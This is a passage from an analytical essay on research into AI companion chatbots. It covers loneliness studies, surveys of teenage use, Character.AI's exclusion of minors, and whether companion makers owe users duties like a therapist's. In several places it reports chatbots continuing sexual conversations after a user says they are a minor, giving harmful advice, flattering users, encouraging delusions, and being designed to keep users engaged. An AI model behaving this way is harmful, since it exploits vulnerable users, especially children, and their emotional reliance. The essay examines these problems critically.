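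The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with a companion replaces time with people. But they measured time with people only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether a user stopped seeing friends after starting to use a companion or turned to the companion after the friends had moved away. When they tested whether the timing of chatbot use mattered, the link with lower well-being was strongest for use around the second survey and weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. This could mean that recent use does the most harm, but the same pattern would appear if people use companions more when their lives are going badly.

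The loss of 63% of the participants between the two surveys adds another uncertainty. Many could not be reached, since nearly 60% of the original group were no longer active on the site where the researchers had recruited them. But those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 among the original 1,182 people to 4.41 among the 439 who returned, partly because the returning group was less happy to begin with. The researchers adjusted for these differences as far as they could in their main analysis.

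### A better evening and a worse year

An AI companion could relieve loneliness every evening and still make someone lonelier over a year. Suppose a man's loneliness is 40 out of 100 when he first downloads an app, and each chat lowers it by 6 points until the next day. Because he feels better, he turns down some invitations, and his friends gradually stop asking. His loneliness before each chat rises by one point a month. After a year, a chat still lowers it by 6 points, from 52 to 46, but that leaves him lonelier than he was before he downloaded the app.

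An adult user could feel better after each chat with an AI companion and still be worse off after a year. Researchers who measured him before and after a single chat would record the benefit but miss the decline, which would show up in surveys taken a year apart. Even then, he might well say truthfully that the companion was the best part of his day.

De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a state that urges people to seek company, so a chatbot that eases loneliness might also reduce contact with other people. A user who feels less lonely after a chat at eight in the evening may not ring anyone at nine, though this only harms him if he has someone to ring. The chat could also put him in a better mood to call a friend. Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users wanted company more in the first two weeks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that chatting removes the urge to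 seek it.

The two sets of findings are compatible, but nobody has shown that the same people experience both effects. To test this, researchers would have to measure users before and after their chats and follow them for a year or more, with a comparison group.

### Who chooses a companion

Lonely people have more reason than others to want an AI companion, so we would expect users to be lonelier than non-users even if companions had no effect. Suppose 30 out of 100 lonely people get one, and 10 out of 100 people who aren't lonely do. Then 30 of the 40 users are lonely (75%), compared with 70 of the 160 non-users (44%). If the companions then cured five of the 30 lonely users of their loneliness, 63% of users would still be lonely, and a survey comparing the two groups would make companions look harmful even though they had helped.

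This kind of selection probably happens. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's app-store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Following people over time only partly solves this problem, because loneliness changes. If a lonely month leads someone to use a companion more, and that use leads to another lonely month, two surveys a year apart can't show how much each contributed.

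In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts to try to account for selection. They found 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who wrote about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who wrote about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't write about AI assistants at all. The researchers matched users with similar histories and compared how much each group had changed.

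Suppose the share of Replika users' posts expressing loneliness rose from 4% before to 7% after, while the share in a matched group rose from 4% to 5%. The estimated effect of Replika is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points. This calculation removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lifelong tendency to feel gloomy, and any trend that affected everyone on Reddit.

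Yuan and colleagues found mixed effects. After users joined the Replika forums, they wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but their writing also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The method can't separate the effects of using Replika from the effects of other events in users' lives at about the time they joined. One user wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, of losing friends, living on a fixed income and being driven a bit crazy by loneliness, and asked whether Replika could help. If many people join at moments like that, their posts may get darker for reasons that have little to do with Replika. Someone who turned to the app because of a bereavement, for example, would also express more grief in their posts.

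The dates are a further problem because Yuan and colleagues identified users from posts made between January 2023 and February 2025, and Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Someone who had used Replika happily for two years but first posted to protest that change would count as a new user. Some of the grief and suicidal language could therefore come from the change rather than from companionship. People who join a forum where others discuss their loneliness may also start to write about their own.

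The researchers interviewed 18 users, who valued the emotional support and a safe place to express themselves. Some gained confidence with people by practising on the companion. Users also described relying on it too much, withdrawing from others and feeling stigma. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the benefits and risks change as the relationship deepens, which a single before-and-after comparison of averages can't show.

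### The students who said Replika kept them alive

The most hopeful claim about AI companions is that they have prevented suicides. It comes from a survey of students who used Replika, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024). The students were lonelier than average and felt highly supported by Replika. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 3% of them reported that it had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

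There is no good reason to doubt these students' sincerity, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of them would have found help elsewhere or survived without it. It also couldn't reach anyone who had deleted Replika because it made things worse, or anyone who had died. The 3% comes from one group of students, so multiplying it by the millions of people who use companions would not estimate how many lives they have saved.

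Later research hasn't settled the matter. Yuan and colleagues found more suicidal language after people joined Replika forums, which seems to point the other way. But both results could occur if people turn to a companion during a crisis, when they write more about suicide, and some of them find that it helps. The trials with ChatGPT, Replika and Jessie didn't use suicidal thoughts as an outcome. The students' Replika ran on GPT-3, which is several generations old, and a current companion might respond to a suicidal user better or worse.

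### Who gains and who loses

An average effect near zero could mean that companions hardly affect anyone, or that they help some people and harm others. OpenAI notes that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, so averages over all users may not show what happens to that group.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) looked for different kinds of user among 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used chatbots socially. Three-quarters of them named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion. They spent an average of five and a half hours a week with it, nearly nine times as long as participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

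The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers. The questions covered practical motives, how enriching the conversations felt, how in tune people felt with the AI, whether they thought it could have feelings, and how far they saw it as part of themselves. The researchers found five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. People often had both practical and personal reasons for using the AI, and they could feel very close to it without believing that it had a mind.

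People in the more bonded groups felt much more relatedness, the sense of care, closeness and belonging that a relationship gives. Loneliness differed only slightly between the groups. Users with close bonds therefore seem to gain something they value from the relationship without being much less lonely in general.

Part of the first result follows from how Sahandi and Banks defined the groups, since anyone in the most bonded group had already said that the companion felt close. The second result is hard to interpret because it comes from one survey with no comparison group of non-users. Similar loneliness now would be an improvement if the most bonded users had been much lonelier before they found a companion, but a worsening if they had been less lonely. Their social lives beforehand are the most likely confounder.

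Other studies hint at which users are more likely to be harmed. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion apps before were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT at the end, after adjusting for their initial dependence. People who tended to form strong attachments became lonelier. These results were exploratory and the study tested many traits, so some may be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues cite research in which intensive use was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who lacked support offline. By contrast, when Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable Replika users with 47 others, the more vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their relationships, though a study this small could easily miss a difference.

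People with few friends who use a companion heavily are probably the most likely to be harmed by it, but they may also benefit the most from an hour of feeling heard. A clinician can't tell from average results whether a particular person is being helped or harmed, and would have to ask how that person spent their evenings before using the companion and how they spend them now.

### Measuring the bond, the dependency and the result

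None of these studies measured working alliance, dependency and mental health in the same people. Fang and colleagues came closest. They measured emotional dependence and loneliness, and at the end of the trial they asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, which both overlap with a bond. People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. Those who thought it recognised their feelings socialised slightly more with other people. The researchers did not ask about goals or tasks, so the trial did not measure alliance in Bordin's full sense.

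Other studies have combined two of the three. The Therabot trial measured both alliance and symptoms. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to talk to a general-purpose chatbot about emotional matters every day and had 60 others carry on as usual. Attachment to the chatbot rose in the first group, but dependency did not. That group also came to enjoy other people's company more, which suggests a bond can grow for a few weeks without the problems clinicians fear.

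Geurtzen and colleagues found that more dependent therapy patients also tended to report a better alliance. If researchers studying AI companions measured only one of these, they could therefore mistake growing dependency for benefit, or a useful bond for harm. They could instead give users the WAI-SR, the Care Dependency Questionnaire and a loneliness scale every month for a year. If users' well-being tended to fall after they came to believe that nothing else would help them, but not after they only grew fonder of the companion, clinicians would have a much better idea of when to worry.

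## Adolescents

The trials with ChatGPT, Replika and Therabot enrolled adults, and their results may not hold for a 14-year-old. Psychotherapy researchers have faced the same problem, because the alliance works somewhat differently with young clients.

Young people with a better alliance also tend to do better in therapy, but the link is weaker than in adults. *Meta-analysis of the prospective relation between alliance and outcome* (2018) pooled 28 studies of 2,419 young people and found a correlation of .19, with a margin of error from .13 to .25. *A three-level meta-analysis on the alliance-outcome association* (2023) found a correlation of .17 across 99 studies of young people. Other estimates range from about .14 to .22, all below the adult figure of .278. Squaring the correlations from the two meta-analyses shows that alliance accounts for 3% to 4% of the variation in young people's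 outcomes, compared with 8% for adults.

Parents may be part of the reason. *Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients* points out that most adults decide for themselves to see a therapist, but many young patients are sent by caregivers or other adults and may doubt that they need therapy. The parents also have to agree with the goals. They might want their son to stop shouting, while he wants them to stop asking about school. Welmers-van de Poll, Roest and colleagues (2017), in *Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Family-Involved Treatment for Youth Problems*, pooled studies of 2,126 families and found a closer link between alliance and outcome when families had sought help than when they had been required to attend. They also mention that speaking freely can be hard. A teenager who tells the therapist about a drug relapse in front of his parents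 may expect to be punished at home.

A girl who opens a companion app has none of these difficulties. She chose it, nobody else is listening, and no parent has a say in what she uses it for. That probably makes it easier to confide, but it also means no adult is checking how things are going.

### The developmental argument

The argument that companions are riskier for adolescents than for adults rests on what people learn at that age. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) write in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that adolescents explore different identities, become more independent of their parents and learn to handle frustration and conflict. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) add in *I am here for you* that young adolescents are very sensitive to what their peers think of them and are still learning to judge what goes on in other minds.

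A companion could interfere with each of these. A 13-year-old boy who thinks his classmates dislike him may find it hard to leave a character that always approves of him. If he tries out being cynical, the character will probably play along, whereas a friend might tell him to drop it. After a quarrel with that friend, he could spend the evening with the character and put off making up. An adult could do the same, but has many more past quarrels to learn from.

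The same facts about adolescence also suggest that AI companions could help. Someone who is exploring an identity may need a place to do it where mistakes have no consequences, and a shy teenager might practise a difficult conversation with an AI character before having it with a person.

Researchers know more about how adolescents differ from adults than about whether those differences make companions more harmful to them. To find out, they would have to compare teenagers and adults who use the same companions, or follow young users and non-users for several years and see how they get on with real friends. The evidence so far is indirect. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a census by an American organisation that advises families on technology, only 35% of children knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones. Adults were not asked the same question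 and might have done no better. Among the 11-to-15-year-olds in Kim and colleagues' research, younger children trusted a warm chatbot slightly more, with age accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust.

### How many young people confide in chatbots

Teenagers who use chatbots seem no more likely than adult users to have turned to them for emotional support or advice. In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots and 12% had used one for this purpose. That is 19% of teenage users, compared with 20% of adult users in a later Pew survey.

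The figure that has most alarmed clinicians is the 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 who said in a survey that they had used a chatbot for mental health advice (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2026). A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The question was broad, covering advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The share among minors must be below 19.2%, because people aged 18 to 21 were more likely than younger teenagers to have used a chatbot this way.

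Of those who had sought advice, 63.3% had told no one. Most of the rest had told a friend, NEJM Clinician reports. Secrecy doesn't prove harm, since many teenagers keep private diaries, but a parent who doesn't know about the conversations can't correct bad advice or understand why a child is upset when the app stops working. Chatbot use was more common among young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months, so they weren't simply avoiding professionals. Some may have used a chatbot between appointments, and people with more problems have more reason to try both.

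Nearly 92% of these users rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful. RAND notes that the high ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice.

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a much higher number, mainly because the survey defined AI companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that this could include ChatGPT. Someone who had once asked ChatGPT for a joke could reasonably have answered yes.

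| Survey | Ages | When | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 13–17 | Spring 2025 | 1,060 | Nearly 75% had used an AI companion, broadly defined |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Autumn 2025 | 1,458 | 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | November 2025 | 1,009 | 19.2% had sought mental health advice from a chatbot |
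| Common Sense Media census | 9–17 | March 2026 | 1,204 | About 32% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI |

The census reports the last figure as 37% of children who use AI, or about 32% of all children. That 32% is well above Pew's 12%, even though the census includes younger children. Use may have grown in the six months between the two surveys, but the difference in wording probably explains more of the gap. A child who once complained to a chatbot about a teacher has discussed a personal problem, but might not call it emotional support. Among the children who had discussed personal problems with AI, a quarter sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

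### Studies of benefit and harm

Kim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with minors. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot was warm and personal, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it was kind but reminded the student that AI has no feelings. In both, the chatbot encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group.

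Of the 253 children who expressed a view, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the plainer one and the rest liked them equally. They rated the warm one as emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and somewhat more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64). The researchers found no reliable difference in how helpful the children found the two chatbots, although the average ratings (4.29 and 3.88) were further apart than those for trust.

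Parents chose the warm chatbot less often, at 53%. The paper describes them in one place as choosing for their child and in another as choosing for themselves, so the gap could come from protectiveness or from personal taste.

Children who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships and more anxiety, the finding that drew most attention. On a scale where the average child scores 50 and most score between 40 and 60, their anxiety averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9 for those who preferred the plainer chatbot. The difference arose mostly because the second group, about 35 children, was calmer than average, while the first group was close to normal. The children who preferred the warm chatbot scored 46.6 for family relationships, which is a little low. These results give some support to the idea that lonely or worried children are drawn to warm chatbots, but most of the children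 who preferred one were probably neither.

The children also only read the conversations, and liking a transcript for a few minutes is very different from depending on a companion. In the British experiment with adults, the appeal of warm chatbots shrank over a month.

#### What teenagers write about companions

To study actual use, Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They had a language model pick out posts that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers. They ended up with excerpts from 3,930 posts by 3,523 people.

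Some of these users described the kind of practice that the hopeful version of the developmental argument predicts. One tried different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt by rehearsing with a character.

Others described companions getting in the way of their lives. One was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people to use a chatbot nearly every day, and another had a panic attack on waking to find the site down. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. There was also some evidence for the worry about identity. One user noticed their own behavior changing because of the characters they often played, and another sometimes couldn't remember whether something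 had happened in a chat or in ordinary life.

These accounts show that such experiences occur, but not how often. The researchers searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, and told the language model to prioritize passages about dependence. They also couldn't check anyone's age. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model missed about a quarter of those it should have classified as written by teenagers, so teenagers who never mention school or their parents are probably under-represented.

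Surveys can give numbers, but they have the same selection problem as surveys of adults. In the Common Sense Media census, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may be seeking support from AI, or that AI may be replacing healthier ways of coping. The survey also counted homework tools and search summaries as AI, so these figures are not specific to companions. Neither is the finding that 42% of daily users said it would be hard to go without AI for a month, since some of these users may depend on it for schoolwork rather than emotional support.

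#### The missing trials

Very few trials or long-term studies of chatbots include minors, and those that do provide almost no evidence about companions. Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026) write in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* that researchers have tested a small number of purpose-built therapeutic chatbots under controlled conditions, but that most teenagers use general-purpose products not designed or validated for mental health support.

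The gap matters most for suicide. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the evidence, calls for studies that follow young users over time. It suggests starting with adolescents at high risk, for example after a hospital stay, and measuring their chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to detect changes in each person. Researchers could then see whether a teenager's chatbot use tends to increase before or after their suicidal thoughts get worse. The review also recommends recording whether participants get treatment. A chatbot might make a bad night easier but still do harm by leading someone to put off seeing a therapist.

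Such studies are difficult to run. Researchers would need parents' consent, but most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice have told nobody about it. Researchers would also have to step in when a participant was in danger, which would change the outcome they were trying to measure.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by posing as a teenager in trouble, messaging a chatbot and judging its replies. Namvarpour and colleagues describe earlier tests of this kind, which used single messages about self-harm, sexual assault, drug use and other crises. They also cite research that documented harmful advice, requests for personal information and sexual conversations that continued after a user said they were a minor.

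Tests like these can reveal a dangerous fault without putting a child at risk. If a character continues a sexual scene after being told that the user is 14, the company has a problem to fix, however rarely it happens. One of the Reddit users reported this behavior, so it isn't limited to artificial tests.

Tests with simulated teenagers show how a chatbot may reply, but not what a real teenager would do after reading the reply, or whether it would help or harm them. An adult's idea of how a 14-year-old writes may also be wrong, and a company can change the model soon after the test. Testing with single messages probably makes chatbots look safer than they are. When Chandra and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated patients, most replies to direct statements about suicide were suitable, but longer conversations went wrong in 67 different ways. Those patients weren't designed as teenagers,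 but there is no obvious reason why long conversations with teenagers would go better.

### What professionals advise

Child-safety organisations and clinicians have given advice without waiting for better studies, and they disagree about how strict to be. Common Sense Media considers companions an "unacceptable risk" for young users, Axios reports. *AI Social Companions and Youth*, a March 2026 guide from Children and Screens, suggests that parents consider prohibiting companions altogether. It also recommends asking children why they use AI and listening without judgement.

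McBain and colleagues urge parents and clinicians to raise the subject themselves. Moore and colleagues, two clinical psychologists and a child psychiatrist, have published guidelines to help clinicians address chatbot safety with teenagers.

A ban at home can make open conversation harder, because a teenager who expects to lose the app if he mentions it has a good reason to keep quiet. In the Common Sense Media census, only a third of children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot told a trusted adult. But a ten-year-old's situation differs from a 17-year-old's, and many parents would reasonably forbid a younger child to use a product that might turn sexual. Nobody has tested which approach works better, so the advice rests on clinical experience and caution.

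### Character.AI and the exclusion of minors

The death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida did more to change policy than any other case. He had fallen in love with a Character.AI chatbot and spent days on end confiding in it and exchanging sexual fantasies with it, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. He became despondent when his mother took away his phone as punishment for misbehaving at school. After he died by suicide, she came to see his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

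She sued Character.AI, and other families also brought cases. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the lawsuits allege the company's characters are responsible for harm to children. Neither these allegations nor a single death can establish how much a chatbot contributed. On the mother's interpretation, the relationship may have been harming her son, in which case somebody needed to end it sooner, but losing it suddenly may also have made him worse, in which case ending it was dangerous too. If both are true, any company with attached teenage users is in a difficult position.

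On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Two hours a day is 14 hours a week, more than twice the average among the adults in Sahandi and Banks's survey. Minors could still make videos and comics with the characters (IBTimes UK, *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*) and read their old chats (EMARKETER, *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*).

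#### How the users reacted

Some teenagers were very upset when Character.AI banned users under 18. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes 13-year-old Olga Lopez as saying, "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." She could presumably still read her old conversations, but she could no longer get replies. Another teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." A third had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available.

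The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed included more measured responses to age restrictions. Some users supported limits on sexual material but objected to losing everything else, because they used the apps for comfort and creative writing. One user had managed their mental health with an app but, as a minor, could no longer use it. Another stopped using a platform over its face verification, fearing they would be hacked or identified.

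All of this comes from people who chose to post or talk to a journalist, so teenagers who moved on easily or were relieved would rarely appear. Some teenagers may have kept their access by lying about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the platform's age limits as weakly enforced and notes that users can easily sign up with a false age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child-safety advocates praised the announcement, but that it also raised questions about how the company would check ages.

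*Disrupted Companionship*, which compared 30 disruptions, detected no added effect for vulnerable groups, but this offers little reassurance about teenagers. The study had few such events to analyse, and it measured whole forums, where adults and teenagers post together. Suppose minors write 10% of a forum's posts, and the share of their posts with suicidal language doubles from 2% to 4%. If the adults' share stays at 2%, the share for the whole forum rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%. A serious effect on minors would therefore be very hard to see, and a teenager who stopped posting wouldn't show up at all.

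The age limit offers a better way to find out. Users who were two months short of 18 in November 2025 lost the characters, while those two months past 18 kept them, though the two groups are otherwise much alike. Comparing many such users before and after the change would be close to a randomised trial of losing a companion, at least for people of about that age. Researchers would need Character.AI's cooperation or a large survey, and they would have to account for users who gave false ages.

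#### A forced ending for safety

The exclusion resembles a forced ending in therapy, where the therapist must stop whether or not the client is ready. The best argument for it is that attachment is no reason to continue something harmful. If a therapist made sexual remarks to a 14-year-old client, nobody would continue the treatment because the client was fond of the therapist. Users described characters that made such remarks and continued after a refusal. If the company couldn't reliably prevent this, or tell which of its young users were in danger, it had a strong case for closing the conversations to all of them. The company said that it did not take the step "lightly" but thought it was right, given the questions about how teenagers should interact with this technology.

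The argument against the exclusion is that it also removed support from teenagers whose conversations were harmless or useful. Some of them had few alternatives, and losing that support could be dangerous. KQED reports that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned of a risk of self-harm or suicide when the ban took effect and asked the state to issue a public service announcement. Users who accepted the need for protection asked for time to adjust and something else to turn to. They would have preferred the company to block only sexual material, though that depends on filters that had already failed some of them.

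Character.AI handled the ending better than some companies have. It gave 27 days' notice, compared with a week for Soulmate and 15 days for the final retirement of GPT-4o. Its daily limit also let users cut down before they had to stop. A therapist who spaces out the last sessions also reduces contact gradually, but asks how the client is coping and makes sure they have somewhere to go for help. A parent would normally do this for a teenager, but may never have heard of the character.

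The evidence supports keeping minors away from sexual and romantic characters, even without trials, because the possible harm is serious and hardly anyone argues that children need them. The evidence is much weaker that a 16-year-old is better off without a character who helps her rehearse a conversation with her father. Companies could reasonably restrict that use too until they can show it is safe, but they would be acting out of caution rather than on measured harm.

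## Whether a therapist's duties apply to companion makers

A therapist who suddenly stops replying to a client can face a complaint to a licensing board. A company that closes a companion overnight usually breaks no rule, at least in the United States. The argument that companies should have duties like a therapist's goes as follows:

1. Whoever invites people to rely on them emotionally owes them care in managing that reliance and in ending it.
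2. Companies that make AI companions invite people to rely on them emotionally.
3. So these companies owe their users care in managing that reliance and in ending it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need some qualification.

The first premise fits therapists well. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment*, therapists have a fiduciary responsibility (a duty to act in someone else's interest) because clients entrust their well-being to them, and this responsibility clearly extends to how therapy ends. The premise also fits friends, up to a point. A woman who encourages a lonely neighbour to confide in her every evening shouldn't simply stop answering the door, though she doesn't have to find him someone else to confide in. But the makers of a television series also invite strong feelings, and few people think they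 owe viewers counselling when they kill off a character.

Unlike a television viewer, a companion's user confides in something that responds, and the company alone decides when to change or close it. The company can also learn from millions of conversations which changes hurt people. It therefore has much of the power that makes a therapist's duties strict, even though it has not agreed to treat anyone. The premise that companion makers owe users care is more plausible if "care" means reasonable care, in proportion to the reliance a company invites and its control over how the relationship ends, rather than everything a therapist owes.

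### Do companies invite reliance?

Replika advertises "the AI companion who cares", which clearly invites users to form an emotional bond with it. Character.AI's case is less clear because users write most of its characters. OpenAI could reasonably say that it never invited anyone to fall in love with ChatGPT.

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 American adults who used chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. Over six months, eight also kept a diary for four weeks, and eight gave a final interview. All 18 used general-purpose chatbots. Most had started with tasks such as coursework or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even an online therapy service's reduced rate. Others had friends but didn't want to burden them.

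Vecchione and colleagues argue that the design of these products encourages reliance, however they are advertised. Chatbots are always available, agree readily and often end a reply with another question. When one participant told a chatbot to stop asking questions, it still sent the last message, a promise not to bother them.

Eighteen volunteers can't show how common this is, and they may think about their chatbot use more than most people do. The researchers also acknowledge that they began the study believing that existing AI governance was inadequate. Interviews also can't show what a company intended, but the argument may not need that. A farmer who sees walkers cross his footbridge every day should put up a sign before he removes it, even if he never invited them to use it. OpenAI has known since at least August 2025 that some users are deeply attached to particular models. For general-purpose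 chatbots, then, a better second premise is that companies invite emotional reliance or knowingly profit from it. This premise gives clearer support to a duty to warn people than to a duty to look after them.

### The psychologist's duties, one by one

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) binds the association's members, and many state licensing boards apply it too, but it does not bind technology companies. The table compares five of the code's duties, numbered by standard, with what a companion maker could do. The numbers may change because a task force was still discussing a revised draft in August 2026, according to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

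| Duty | What a psychologist must do | What a companion maker could do | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent (10.01) | Explain early on what therapy involves, its likely course, the fees and the limits of confidentiality | State that the companion may change or close, and who can read the conversations | A likely course, since nobody has set a goal |
| Competence (2.01) | Work within the limits of their training and experience | Test long conversations with clinicians' help, and direct users in crisis to people | Supervised practice with clients |
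| Avoiding exploitation (3.08) | Never exploit clients | Stop companions pleading with users to stay, and keep confidences out of advertising | The ban on sex with clients (10.05) |
| Planning for interruption (3.12, 10.09) | Plan for clients' care in case of illness, death or a change of job | Set money aside for a closing period, and let users export their chats and persona | A colleague who can take over |
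| Not abandoning clients (10.10) | Before ending, offer counselling about the ending and suggest other providers where appropriate | Give notice, explain the reason and encourage other sources of support | A judgement that this client is ready to stop |

Informed consent would be the easiest duty to copy, but it is hard to time. A user who is warned on the first day may only want help with a spreadsheet and have no reason to care whether the chatbot's manner will change. If users drift into relying on the chatbot, as most of the interviewees did, the company would need to repeat the warning once the conversations become personal.

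Planning for interruption would cost more. Many therapists leave instructions naming a colleague who will contact their clients if they die. A company that has run out of money can't pay for another month of servers, so it would have to set aside the money for them while business is good. It could also prepare an export tool.

The ban on sex with clients shows why the psychologists' code can't apply unchanged to companion makers. A psychologist may never have a sexual relationship with a current client, but some companion apps sell romance and erotic role play to adults. The ban exists partly because therapists could use clients' trust to satisfy their own desires. Software has no such desires, as far as anyone knows, but the company that owns it wants revenue. The nearest equivalent may be a rule against using customers' romantic attachment to sell them upgrades or keep them from cancelling.

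### Did users agree to this?

Companies could reply that their customers know they bought a product and know that software changes. Terms of service also usually let the company change or withdraw the product.

The interviewees knew they were talking to software. One man, who had built a romantic persona on ChatGPT, told Vecchione and colleagues that he had thought, "I know you're not real, but I really, really wish you were here". He said OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it withdrew GPT-4o, and he called the copy he made on another platform "a xerox of a Xerox". The change hurt him even though he understood what the product was. Users can know that a companion is software without knowing when the company will change it or what help it will offer.

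Someone who signed up knowing that the company retires models on two weeks' notice still has less to complain about than someone who had no warning. This is a reason for companies to disclose their retirement plans, since most users can't learn of them any other way.

Vecchione and colleagues doubt that more information would change much, because many participants already recognised the risks but carried on for lack of an alternative. A company isn't to blame for the price of therapy, but a sudden closure is likely to do the most harm to people with nowhere else to turn.

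Another objection is that nobody agreed to treatment, but the duties not to exploit people and not to disappear without warning don't seem to depend on such an agreement. A teacher or a priest hasn't agreed to treat anyone either, and both would do wrong to exploit what people confide in them. The objection does remove the duties that depend on treatment. A company hasn't promised to relieve anyone's depression, and without an agreed goal it has no good way to decide that a user is ready to stop.

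### Adults who don't want protecting

Therapeutic caution can insult an adult who is content with an AI companion. A widower who talks to his companion every evening may not want a monthly suggestion that he join a walking group, and he could ask for advice on his social life if he wanted it.

This is a strong objection to duties that restrict users, such as time limits or compulsory breaks, but it has little force against duties that restrict only the company. Notice of a shutdown, a copy of the conversations and an honest account of what has changed all leave the widower freer to decide what to do. A duty to encourage other support falls between the two. A companion could suggest such support once and let him turn off further suggestions, unless he seems to be in danger.

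The line is harder to draw when users want a limit but can't keep to it. Some interviewees wrote standing instructions telling their chatbots not to flatter them, and one said, "I kind of wish my chatbot would fight with me a little bit more." Vecchione and colleagues think it unfair to leave this work to people in distress. They suggest letting users set their own stopping points and having chatbots wind down when a conversation becomes long or repetitive. Holding users to a stopping point they chose while calm is hardly paternalistic, though an automatic wind-down might be.

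### Could a duty of continuity keep unsafe models running?

If companies had to preserve companions, they might be unable to withdraw a model that encourages delusions or sexual conversations with children. Even a weaker duty might make them hesitate to fix a fault users had grown fond of.

Under Standard 10.10 of the psychologist's code, therapists must end treatment when it is harming the client, or when the client no longer needs it or is unlikely to benefit. They must also take care in how they end it. A company with the same duty could withdraw a harmful model, but it would have to explain why and help users afterwards.

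Giving notice is difficult when the model itself is harmful. If a model is encouraging someone's delusions, two weeks' notice means two more weeks of encouragement. The company could tighten the model's filters during that time or, if the danger is serious, withdraw it at once and give the explanation and support later. It would also need to show that the danger was real, because a company could cite safety when it only wants to save money on an old model.

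A duty to end the relationship with care therefore doesn't require a company to run every model forever. Users of a safe model could still argue for keeping it available alongside its successor for a long time, although in the experiments where people imagined an update, the option to go back relieved only part of the mourning they expected.

### What the law requires

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues find four common themes: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. None of the four covers changes to a companion's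 persona or the closure of a service.

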